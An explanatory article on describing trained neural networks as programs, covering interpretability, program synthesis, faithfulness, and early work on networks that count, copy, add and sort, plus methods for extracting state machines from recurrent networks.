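# Describing trained neural networks as programs: program synthesis and symbolic abstraction in interpretability

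## What does it mean to describe a trained network as a program?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. On some tasks, though, that procedure may be one that a programmer could have written in a few lines, such as adding two binary numbers column by column and carrying the one, or keeping the larger of two values. Some researchers try to recover such procedures from the network as code.

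This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, "potentially in a format as explicit as pseudocode". Such a description is a symbolic abstraction, which replaces the network's long lists of numbers with discrete variables and named operations.

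### A network small enough to read

A network's weights are numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes from a particular input. A typical unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice in this literature is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

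Suppose a network has to return the larger of two numbers, a and b. One neuron is enough, together with a direct connection that carries b to the output:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

The neuron's incoming weights are 1 (on a) and −1 (on b), and its outgoing weight is 1. With a = 7 and b = 4 its activation is 3, and the output is 4 + 3 = 7. With a = 4 and b = 7 its activation is 0, and the output is again 7.

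Doubling both incoming weights and halving the outgoing one leaves the network's output unchanged. For 7 and 4, the neuron computes ReLU(14 − 8) = 6, and the output is still 4 + 6/2 = 7. Any positive factor λ works, because ReLU(λz) = λ · ReLU(z). *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the family of weight settings connected by such rescalings a "scale orbit". In a larger network, every neuron between input and output has its own scale factor. Neurons in the same layer can also swap places along with their weights, a symmetry that *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) lists beside rescaling. If the small network had no direct connection from b to the output, it would need two more neurons to pass b through, as ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). Its three neurons could then be ordered in six ways and rescaled by three independent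 factors, and all the resulting weight settings would implement the same program.

Raw weights look like noise even where the computation is simple. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which introduces MIPS, a method for turning small recurrent networks into Python, attributes this noise to random initialization. Many different sets of weights produce identical behaviour, and the random starting values determine which set training reaches. A program that describes the network's computation omits the differences between these sets.

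### Recurrent networks, transformers and their variables

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and passes a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Two functions define the network. One computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current input, and the other computes the output from the hidden state. When the network adds binary numbers, for example, the hidden state has to hold the carry.

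A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, works on all positions of a sequence in parallel. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector for each position and compares queries with keys to get scores. For each reading position, the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The full table of weights is softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K hold the queries and keys and d is the number of entries in each key. Each position then takes in a mixture of information from other positions in those proportions. Feed-forward layers, made of neurons much like the one above, process each position separately.

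Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares a trained neural network to a compiled program. The weights correspond to the binary file, the activations to the memory and the architecture to the processor. Someone who reverse engineers a binary must first divide its memory into variables, since a line such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Anyone who wants to describe a network as a program must likewise divide its activations into variables.

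Superposition can make it hard to identify the variables in a network. A network in superposition stores more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two activations can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane. Reading off one feature then also picks up −0.5 of each of the others, but a ReLU removes this error as long as only one feature is present at a time. Neither activation corresponds to a single feature, so a researcher who treats each activation as a variable will start from the wrong variables.

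### Program synthesis and what counts as a specification

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification. The survey *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) describes it as typically a search through a space of possible programs. The form of the specification greatly affects what the search can find.

A specification can be a verbal request, such as "sort these names". Language models that write code often work from such requests, but ordinary language leaves cases open, such as whether capitals come before lowercase letters. A specification can also be a set of input-output examples. Gulwani and colleagues mention a user of FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature, who gives one example, in which "John Smith" becomes "Smith, J.". Millions of programs that FlashFill can express may fit that example, and most of them are not what the user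 meant.

The specification can also be a trained network. We can then generate as many examples as we need by running the network on new inputs, and we can inspect every activation. The closest precedent in the survey is deobfuscation, where the specification is itself a program that somebody has made hard to read.

A network is an odd specification because it includes its own mistakes. If training had left the max network's outgoing weight at 0.98 instead of 1, the network would return 6.94 for the inputs 7 and 4. A program meant to explain the network should also return 6.94, while one meant to replace it should return the correct answer, 7.

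The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length. Gulwani and colleagues report that the best program optimiser of the time could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, while finding an expert implementation of MD5, a standard hash function, would mean exploring 10⁵⁹⁴³. The usual remedy is to limit the search to programs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language whose operations suit one kind of computation. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of synthesis methods, calls this restriction the most fundamental technique for making a search from examples tractable.

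The choice of language affects which programs can fit a set of examples. *Herb.jl* (2025), a paper on a software library for program synthesis, uses a language with the positive integers, the variable x, addition and multiplication. If the examples are 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, every program in that language that fits them computes 2x + 1. If the language also has subtraction, 2x + 1 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits the examples equally well, but for x = 4 it returns 15 where 2x + 1 returns 9. Choosing a language therefore involves a guess about the answer. With the larger language, the synthesiser needs another reason to prefer 2x + 1, usually that it is shorter. Searching for a short formula that fits given input-output data is called symbolic regression. For networks, the language may be ordinary Python or something closer to the architecture, such as RASP, whose basic operations mirror a transformer's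 layers.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that the strength of neural networks lies in learning, not execution. Training can improve the weights a little at a time because calculus supplies a direction for each step, but a search over Python programs has no such direction. When the goal is a program, Tegmark and Omohundro therefore recommend training a network to find the algorithm and then translating that algorithm into code.

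### Same outputs, same steps, few lines

People who speak of "the program" that a network runs usually want a program that matches the network's outputs, goes through the same internal steps, and is short enough for a person to read. A recovered program can easily have some of these properties without the others.

Suppose a table lists every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 with the larger number of each pair. It agrees with the max network on all 10,000 pairs, so judged by outputs alone it is a correct program for that range. But it has no entry for 100 and 3, and a reader could take a long time to notice the rule. Tables also grow quickly. A table for adding two ten-digit binary numbers needs 2²⁰ rows, about a million, while the adder that Michaud and colleagues extracted from a network covers them in eleven lines of Python. Olah makes the general point that code describes behaviour over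 an enormous space of inputs without growing exponentially with that space, which is what lets programmers understand software.

Even a short program with the right outputs can have the wrong steps. The larger of two numbers is also half of their sum plus half of the distance between them:

max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|) / 2

For 7 and 4 this gives (11 + 3)/2 = 7. A network can implement it with two neurons, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), whose sum is the distance between a and b. The two formulas agree on every input, but the networks that implement them have different internal activations. When a = 4 and b = 7, the original network's single neuron is at 0, while the alternative's second neuron is at 3. Nobody can tell from the outputs alone which formula a given network computes. Faithfulness is the degree to which a description matches the network's internal computation, not only its outputs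 on a test set. Formal tests for faithfulness change activations and measure the result.

A program can reproduce every step of a network's computation and still be useless to a reader. Michaud and colleagues note that if a network's training data are discrete, lookup tables for each layer fully define how it works. So does a Python file containing the weights and the rules for multiplying them. Much of a program's value as an explanation therefore comes from its brevity, which is hard to measure because a program's length depends on the language. A program that computes a maximum is a single call in a language with a built-in max operation. A language could also have a built-in command that runs the network, and then every network would have a one-word program. Program length is therefore meaningful only if researchers choose the language before they see the results.

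A short program that describes a trained network may not exist. An ordinary binary normally comes from source code that people wrote, whereas training produces weights directly. Olah warns that people who want a short explanation from interpretability may be disappointed, and should expect the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated computer program.

### Labels and circuits

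Much interpretability research produces something less than a program, commonly a plain-English label for a neuron, often written by a language model. An accurate label for the neuron in the max network would be "active when a is larger than b". This label doesn't specify how active the neuron is, so it also fits a step that returns 1 whenever a is larger than b. With that step in place of the neuron, the network would return 5 for 7 and 4 instead of 7.

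*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) makes the same criticism of natural-language descriptions in general, because they may be ambiguous or hard to formalise. Researchers can run a program and compare its output with the component's on new inputs, or substitute it for the component and check whether the network still works. A large part of the appeal of programs is that researchers have many more ways to detect a wrong program than a wrong label.

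Another common product is a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. To find one, researchers often use ablation, in which they remove a component, or replace its output with a constant, and see what changes. If they set the neuron's output in the max network to zero, the network always outputs b, which is right when a is 4 and b is 7 but wrong when a is 7 and b is 4. The neuron is therefore part of the circuit, along with the direct connection from b. The circuit diagram shows where the computation happens but not which operation is performed, since a network that computes b + ReLU(a + b) would have the same diagram.

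### What the program would be good for

The most ordinary use of a program description is debugging. Suppose a network was trained to return the larger of two numbers, a and b, using only non-negative inputs, and it learned ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b), where b passes through its own neuron. This formula is correct whenever b is zero or more, so no test on data like the training data will reveal a fault. But for a = −3 and b = −5, it returns 2 instead of −3. Someone who can read the formula can see the problem with negative numbers without running a test.

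Formal verification goes further by seeking a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on all inputs. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for AI safety is to run powerful AI systems only as code that comes with a machine-checkable proof of compliance. They think such code will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. A network would do the learning, and a second AI system with full access to its weights could then convert what the network had learned into code. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The checker for Metamath, a system of formal mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python. The idea already works on a very small scale. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove their extracted adder correct for any binary numbers, not only those in the test set,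 though they did this partly by hand.

But such a proof covers only the program, not the network it came from. It is useful only if the two agree on every input, or if people run the program instead of the network, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. They expect the program to perform as well as the network, which seems optimistic. An adder fits into eleven lines, but nobody has shown that everything a language model has learned would fit into code of a manageable size. Somebody also has to write the specification, and "safe" is much harder to define formally than "adds correctly".

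Hayes and colleagues hope that programs that can stand in for parts of a network will also let people change those parts deliberately. In the max network, the formula b + ReLU(a − b) makes one such change obvious. The smaller number is a − ReLU(a − b), so to make the network return it, one only has to send a instead of b along the direct connection and flip the sign of the ReLU's outgoing weight. The same edit would be much harder to spot from the weights of a larger network whose neurons had been rescaled and reordered.

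Researchers also hope to learn new algorithms by describing networks as programs. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that trained networks already translate text better than anything people know how to code, so the weights must hold algorithmic knowledge that nobody has written down. Michaud and colleagues note that their method uses no human-written code as training data and could in principle find an algorithm that nobody knows. For binary addition, it found the ripple-carry adder, which engineers have used for decades. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest measuring progress by building a collection of networks trained on data from known algorithms and asking researchers to recover each algorithm, or an equivalent one, from the network. Their example is a network trained on unsorted lists and their sorted versions, from which researchers would have to extract whatever sorting method it had learned.

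## What did early work show about networks that learn to sort, count and execute algorithms?

Researchers were training networks to sort, copy and add long before Tegmark and Omohundro proposed sorting as a test of program extraction. Most of them wanted to see whether a network could learn an algorithm at all. They usually measured success by length generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training. A few also looked inside the trained networks and wrote down the procedure they thought they saw.

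### Counting with a recurrent network

The notation aⁿbⁿ describes strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. A device that recognises these strings has to keep track of how many a's it has read, and n has no upper limit. A finite-state machine, which moves between finitely many states by a fixed rule, therefore can't recognise them all.

Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman showed in 1999 that a simple recurrent network can learn to process a language of this kind by counting up and down. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) extended the result to tasks in which the network also copies and stores its counts. *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (Gers and Schmidhuber, 2001) reported better results with long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent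 network that has a second vector, the cell state, in addition to its hidden state. The LSTM networks also learned aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which to Gers and Schmidhuber's knowledge no recurrent network had done before. In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters* (2002), Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber changed the training algorithm, and networks trained only on strings with n up to 10 handled strings with n of 1,000 and more.

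The LSTM's update rule makes counting easy. Each entry of the cell state changes as follows:

c_new = f · c_old + i · g

Here f and i are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current symbol and the hidden state, and g is a proposed change between −1 and 1. If training pushes both gates close to 1, and makes g close to 1 for a and close to −1 for b, the cell adds one for every a and subtracts one for every b. On aaabbb it goes through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the final zero means that there are as many a's as b's. Another unit must store whether a b has appeared, so that the network can reject abab.

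Trained networks do something close to this. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) plots the cell state of an LSTM that was trained only on strings with n up to 10 but worked for n above 10,000. Every a moved the state by about 0.4 in one direction. The first b shifted it sideways, presumably marking the change of phase, and the state then moved back in steps in the opposite direction. The paper also examines a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate cell state. Its steps were uneven, and it miscounted on longer strings.

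Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explained the difference. A GRU's new state is a weighted average, u · h_old + (1 − u) · g, of its old state and a proposed value between −1 and 1. An average of two numbers in that range stays in that range, so the state can't keep growing by a fixed step. If a computer keeps three decimal places, each unit has only 1,999 possible values between −1 and 1. The state of a simple recurrent network with a squashing function such as tanh is bounded in the same way, but an LSTM's cell state is not. The trained LSTMs in the paper counted slightly imprecisely, so "add one, subtract one" is an idealisation of what they compute, and small errors should add up on long enough strings.

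Counting became one of the better understood cases. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) proves that idealised LSTMs recognise only languages that a machine with counters can recognise. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) describes a network trained on six kinds of interleaved brackets. Six of its eight hidden units behaved like separate counters. However, LSTMs failed when two kinds of bracket had to nest correctly. Counters can't detect the error in "([)]" because each kind of bracket balances on its own.

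Test scores were a poor guide to how well these networks generalised. In *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018), networks with different random starting weights reached similar losses on aⁿbⁿcⁿ but generalised to different lengths. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) points to a weakness in how an LSTM reads its counter. The output layer receives the cell state only after a tanh, and tanh(5) and tanh(6) both round to 1.000, so even when the cell holds the correct count, the output layer receives nearly the same value for different counts. Other researchers later extracted whole state machines from recurrent networks, and a counting mechanism has since been found in a production language model.

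### The Neural Turing Machine

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, gave a network an external memory. In most of their experiments, the memory was a table of 128 locations with 20 numbers each. A controller network reads and writes this table through "heads". Gradient training needs operations that vary smoothly, so a head accesses every location to some degree, with weights w(i) that add up to one, whereas an ordinary computer accesses one address at a time. Reading returns the sum of w(i) · M(i), where M(i) is the vector at location i. Writing partly erases each location and adds new content, both in proportion to w(i).

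A head can set its weights by content, comparing a query with every stored vector, or by shifting its previous weights to neighbouring locations. Shifts tend to spread the weights out. If a head starts with all its weight on one location and the shift is slightly imprecise, it may end up with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on three adjacent locations. The architecture counters this by raising each weight to a power and rescaling. Squaring, for example, gives about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015.

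Graves and colleagues trained the machine to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors, then tested it on sequences of up to 120. A plain LSTM broke down soon after length 20, while the Neural Turing Machine went on copying with few mistakes. The heads' movements were easy to follow. During input, the write head moved along the memory one location at a time, and during output the read head visited the same locations in the same order. From this, the researchers inferred a program, which in condensed form is:

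```
head = start
while input continues:
    memory[head] = next input vector
    head = head + 1
head = start
repeat:
    output memory[head]
    head = head + 1
```

This is an early example of a readable program inferred from a network's internal behaviour. But Graves and colleagues only said they believed it described what the network did, and did not test it by intervening on the network. The program also would not make the network's mistakes. On the sequence of length 120, the network output one vector twice and every later vector one place late.

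In a related task, Graves and colleagues trained the network to copy a sequence a given number of times, from one to ten, and then output an end marker. When asked for more than ten repetitions, the network still copied fairly accurately but failed to track the number of repetitions, and it output the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh.

For sorting, each input consisted of 20 vectors with random priorities between −1 and 1, and the network had to return the 16 with the highest priority in order. The researchers chose 16 because they wondered whether the network would discover heap sort, a standard method that arranges items in a tree. What they found looked more like putting letters into pigeonholes. The network seemed to write each vector to a location that depended almost linearly on its priority, and then to read the locations in order. That works when priorities are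 spread out. If all 20 priorities lay between 0.50 and 0.51, a linear rule covering the whole memory would send them to places less than one location apart. Nobody would guess this weakness from a low test error on evenly spread priorities. (Researchers have since recovered a readable sorting program from an ordinary transformer.)

*Modular Neural Computer* (2026) describes two successors to the Neural Turing Machine. Differentiable Neural Computers added better ways to allocate memory, and Sparse Access Memory reduced the overhead of accessing every location. Despite its name, a Neural Turing Machine with finite precision is no more powerful than a finite-state machine, because its memory doesn't grow with the input, as *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) notes.

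### The Neural GPU and its long carries

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, argued that Neural Turing Machines are slow and hard to train because they work one step at a time. Their Neural GPU places the whole input in a grid of vectors and updates every position at once. Each position's new value depends only on its immediate neighbours, and the same rule applies everywhere, as in Conway's Game of Life. For an input of length n, the network performs n rounds of updates, so the total work grows with n², which is enough for long multiplication.

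Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on binary numbers of up to 20 bits. On tests with up to 2,000 bits, the best networks added and multiplied without error. An LSTM with attention, trained the same way, got 73% of additions right at 25 bits and none at 100. The Neural GPU also learned to sort a string of zeros and ones, which amounts to counting the zeros. They trained it on lengths of up to 41 and found no errors at lengths of up to 4,001.

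These were the best of 729 training runs per task, and usually only a few of the 729 worked at 2,000 bits. Kaiser and Sutskever did not write down the algorithm that any of the networks used, but they could tell from videos of the activations that the network duplicated a sequence by moving part of it downwards at each step. A perfect score at a hundred times the training length seemed good evidence that the network had learned real addition.

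A year later Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, showed why it wasn't. When we add two random binary numbers, a carry passes through a column only if exactly one of its two bits is 1, which happens half the time. The chance that a carry passes through k more columns is therefore 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for k = 20. Using longer random numbers barely lengthens the carries. In a random sum of two 2,000-bit numbers, the longest carry typically runs for about ten columns, and only about one such sum in two thousand contains one longer than twenty.

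Price and colleagues tested their networks on sums built to have long carries. The networks got more than 99% of long random sums right, but typically failed once a carry had to travel more than about 20 columns. Adding long carries to the training data, which used 20-digit numbers, did not fix this. The networks then usually handled carries of length 20 but not of length 30.

Price and colleagues also trained a decimal adder 1,121 times with different random seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. For 94% of the networks, this was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. They estimated, by rough extrapolation, that it would take 200 million training runs to find a network that could carry across 1,000 digits.

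Networks failed at multiplication in stranger ways. One network multiplied random 100-digit decimal numbers with less than 1% error and computed 2 × 2 correctly, but it returned a long string of wrong digits when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Another network failed on 38 of the 100 products of single digits padded in this way. Different networks failed on different padded examples, so averaging several networks would remove these errors, but all of them failed on long carries.

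Long carries matter for recovering a program because many of these networks behaved like an adder whose carries stop after about 20 columns. Such an adder gives the same answers as ordinary addition on nearly every random test, so a researcher who checked a recovered program only on random tests would probably have written down ordinary addition instead. The Neural GPU went through further redesigns. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) includes pictures of all 96 activation maps as a network multiplies two 50-digit numbers. They show the whole computation, but not in a form close to code.

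### Learning from execution traces

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by training a network on the steps of an algorithm as well as its answers. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) did this with an LSTM that works on a scratch pad. At each step, the network reads only the scratch-pad values under a few pointers, then chooses a subprogram to call, the arguments to pass to it and whether to return to the caller. It learns from execution traces, which record every call that a correct program would make.

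To sort [9, 2, 5] by bubble sort, for instance, the main program calls a subprogram that sweeps through the list, swapping 9 with 2 and then 9 with 5, which leaves [2, 5, 9]. Another subprogram returns the pointers to the start, and a counting pointer moves one place to record the completed sweep. Two more sweeps make no swaps, and the network stops when the counting pointer reaches the end of the list.

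Reed and de Freitas trained a network on 1,216 traces of sorting lists with 2 to 20 numbers. It could sort lists of up to about 60 numbers, while an LSTM trained only on inputs and outputs failed beyond 25. Around length 60, the network's sweeps began to take the wrong number of steps. Since every call in the trace has a name, they could see that the fault was in counting rather than, say, comparing two numbers. For addition, they used traces for 1 to 20 digits, and the network made no errors at any length they tried, up to 3,000 digits.

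Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, traced such failures to the hidden state. In the original traces, the addition program loops over all the columns within a single call, and the LSTM's hidden state persists through the loop. The network can therefore learn to depend on irrelevant facts, such as how many columns it has already added. They rewrote the traces so that the program adds one column, moves the pointers and then calls itself. The architecture resets the hidden state to zero at every call, so the state no longer carries over from one column to the next.

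A bubble sorter trained on 100 of the original, looping traces, with lists no longer than two, sorted 6.7% of lists of length 3 and none of length 8. When trained on fully recursive traces instead, it sorted every test list, up to length 90. Such short training lists put the looping version at a disadvantage, since it had done far better when Reed and de Freitas trained it on lists of up to 20. The quicksort comparison is fairer. After training on four traces of lists of length 5, the looping version sorted all lists of length 7, 30% at length 20 and none at length 70, while the recursive version sorted every list at all three lengths.

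Recursion also made it possible to prove that the network adds numbers of any length correctly. Each call now lasts a fixed number of steps, and each pointer reads one of only eleven symbols, the ten digits or an end marker, so only finitely many sequences of observations can occur within a call. Cai and colleagues worked out these sequences, chose inputs that would produce them all, and checked that the network made the same calls as the correct program every time. Because a long sum is a chain of such calls, this check covers sums of any length. They did the same for quicksort, for a variant of bubble sort and for topological sort, which orders the nodes of a graph so that every arrow points forward. The looping version also passed every addition test, up to 5,000 digits, but its correctness was not proved.

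This proof covers the network itself, whereas the Dafny proof by Michaud and colleagues covers only the adder they extracted. But somebody has to know the algorithm beforehand, because an ordinary program generates the traces, and Cai and colleagues needed the same program to work out which cases to check. Researchers therefore can't discover an unknown algorithm by studying a network trained this way, and if they find bubble sort in it, they have mostly recovered what was in the training data. The proof also depends on the small alphabet. Cai and colleagues concede that there could be too many cases to check if the inputs were images of handwritten digits instead of symbols.

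### Graph networks and the CLRS benchmark

Researchers continued to train networks on intermediate steps in neural algorithmic reasoning, which teaches networks to imitate textbook algorithms. This work mostly uses graph neural networks, which keep a vector for every node of a graph and repeatedly update it from the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The standard benchmark, CLRS-30, takes 30 algorithms from the textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. According to *Modular Neural Computer*, they cover sorting, searching, dynamic programming, graphs, strings and geometry. Later work trained a single network on many of them at once.

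The structure of a graph network closely resembles some of these algorithms. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node by repeatedly updating each node's distance to the smallest value, over its neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting edge. Suppose an edge of length 2 leads from the source to u, an edge of length 3 leads from u to v, and an edge of length 7 leads directly from the source to v. After one round v has distance 7, and after two rounds it has distance 5.

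He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, applied circuit-finding methods from mechanistic interpretability to such networks. They trained a network with two layers, enough for two rounds of Bellman-Ford, on a few graphs with at most 6 nodes, and tested it on hundreds of graphs with up to 200 nodes. Training penalised large weights, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero. To score a connection, they fed the network a normal graph and a corrupted one, with all edge lengths set to zero and the source marking reversed. They used gradients to estimate how much the change in the connection's input would affect the output. They then assembled the highest-scoring connections into complete paths from input to output.

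The circuit they found used 10 of the network's 18,240 connections, the same 10 that earlier theory had predicted. On its own, it did slightly better than the full network, with a test error of 0.0545 against 0.0578, and removing it raised the error to more than 21,000. This is much stronger evidence than Graves and colleagues had for their copying program, but the case was favourable. The network takes the minimum over neighbours by design, so it had to learn only the addition, and ranking connections by the size of their weights was enough to find the same circuit.

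More surprisingly, the full network performed well on large graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the final 10-connection circuit did not work on its own until about 3,000. In between, the network relied on a larger circuit, which the penalty gradually pruned. Extracting a program as soon as test performance was good would therefore have produced a more complicated one.

He and colleagues then trained a network on shortest distances and breadth-first search together. Breadth-first search finds which nodes one can reach from the source and pays no attention to the lengths of edges. The network classified every node in the test set correctly. Inspecting the circuit by hand, the researchers found that it did not run breadth-first search at all. It took its internal value d for the shortest distance and computed:

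score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 · d

The network classifies a node as reachable when the score is positive, which happens when d is below about 9. An unreachable node keeps a huge starting distance, so its score is very negative. The formula implies that the network would misclassify a reachable node at the end of very long edges, but no example in the test set showed this.

In their larger experiment, they trained one network on seven graph algorithms. Test accuracy ranged from 36% for depth-first search to 98% for breadth-first search. The circuits, each less than 1% of the network's connections, overlapped most for related tasks, such as three algorithms that all use edge lengths. He and colleagues suggest that this sharing may explain why training on related tasks together often helps. The overlapping circuits might share a subroutine or a shortcut like the one above, and an overlap score doesn't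 show which.

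## How is a state machine or a Python program recovered from a recurrent network?

Graves and colleagues inferred their copying program by watching a network's heads move through memory. Researchers can work more systematically with recurrent networks that read symbols from a small alphabet. They can treat the network as a finite-state machine, look for its states, and record how each symbol moves it from one state to another.

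### Dividing the hidden space into states

Suppose a network reads strings of 0s and 1s and has to accept those with an odd number of 1s. A state machine for this task needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. But the network's hidden state is a vector of real numbers, and it may be slightly different for every string. Extracting a state machine from the network therefore requires deciding which vectors count as the same state.

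In 1996 Omlin and Giles divided a recurrent network's hidden space into boxes by cutting the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, and treated each box as a state. They started from the box containing the network's initial hidden state, fed the network each possible symbol, and recorded which box each resulting hidden vector fell into. They repeated this from each new box until they found no more. They used a single vector from each box to determine where its transitions led.

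The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. With five intervals per unit, a network with 8 hidden units, the size Omlin and Giles used, has 390,625 boxes, and one with 100 units has about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Other researchers used clustering methods such as k-means, which sorts the hidden vectors into k groups of nearby points. They had to choose k in advance, and if it was too small, vectors from different states ended up in the same group. They usually tried several values and kept the machine that looked best.

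Researchers had reason to look for a state machine in networks trained on simple tasks. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (1994) describes networks that were trained only on short strings but often classified every test string correctly, up to length 1,000. These networks appeared to emulate finite-state machines.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1993), had already objected to extracting machines by dividing up the hidden space. He started from the textbook definition, under which two states are the same if and only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Two hidden vectors can be very close together and still lead to different outputs for some future inputs.

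One of Kolen's examples is the rule x → 2x mod 1, which doubles a number and drops the whole part. The output is A if x is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is above 2/3. Starting from either 0.300 or 0.301, the first eight outputs are A, B, A, B, C, B, A, B. The ninth is C for 0.300 and A for 0.301. The gap between the two numbers doubles at every step, so using smaller regions only delays the point at which the outputs differ.

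Kolen showed that a recurrent network with three hidden units can behave in the same way. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After ten steps all the points gave the same output, but after 17 steps some gave A and others gave B. If a researcher treats the ball as one state, the extracted machine's transitions will seem random, although the network is deterministic.

His other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the wheel at regular intervals and writes "l" if the dot is on the left and "r" if on the right. This produces runs such as rrrlll, in which the two counts differ by at most one. Runs from many wheels with different speeds make up a language much like aⁿbⁿ, which no finite-state machine can recognise. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce runs of three symbols in nearly equal numbers,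 and the language belongs to a more complex class. Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias makes a continuous system equivalent to a finite-state machine.

The wheel example is somewhat artificial. A wheel has no outputs of its own, so the observer has to make up the symbols, whereas a trained classifier accepts or rejects a string regardless of how anyone divides its hidden space. Kolen also made an exception for engineers who only want a working state machine and discard the network once they have it, because they don't need to care whether the network worked the same way.

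Some researchers responded by changing the network. Das and Mozer assumed that their task needed only finitely many states, and that the network's vector was always one of these states plus some noise from inaccurate weights. Their network clusters its hidden vectors during training, so that discrete states can form as it learns. (A recent architecture, the Discrete Transformer, applies a similar idea to transformers.)

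### Asking the network questions

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) came closer to Kolen's definition of a state. It used L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a finite-state machine by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the teacher accepts a particular string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must give a counterexample, which is a string on which the machine is wrong.

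Queries make the problem much easier. Finding the smallest machine that fits a fixed list of labelled strings is NP-hard in general, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes, so no known method is fast in every case. With both kinds of query, L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states.

A trained network can serve as the teacher, answering a membership query by classifying the string. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can compare the proposed state machine and the network on infinitely many strings. If the two nearly agree, random testing may take a very long time to find a difference, as with the Neural GPU's failures on long carries.

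Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second machine by dividing the network's hidden space and compare it with the one L* proposes. If the two machines disagree on a string, at least one of them does not match the network, and running the network on that string shows which.

Suppose L* has proposed the correct two-state machine for the network that accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. The second machine begins with the whole hidden space as a single region, so it treats the empty string and "1" as the same state. The two-state machine and the network both reject the empty string and accept "1", so the division of the hidden space must be too coarse. The method then fits a boundary between the hidden vectors for these two strings, which adds exactly one region, and starts the comparison again. This time the machines agree and the search ends. If the network's output had matched the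 second machine's instead, L* would have received the string on which the machines disagreed as a counterexample and revised its proposal.

This procedure splits a region only when actual inputs require it, and it works the same way for any number of hidden units. Every state in the final machine also comes from the network's behaviour on particular strings. The regions only help to find those strings, so the choice of regions matters much less than it did for the methods Kolen criticised.

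Weiss and colleagues used the method on networks that had reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data for simple languages. The extraction produced strings that some of these networks misclassified, showing that they had not learned the intended language.

Even if the two machines agree, the network may still differ from both. For some networks, the comparison also ran for a long time and led to machines with more than 30,000 states. Weiss and colleagues limited the time and size and returned the last machine L* had proposed, which usually still matched the network well. Some networks have no exact finite-state equivalent. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes some recurrent networks that represent a machine's states as regions of their hidden space and others that learn languages no finite-state machine can process.

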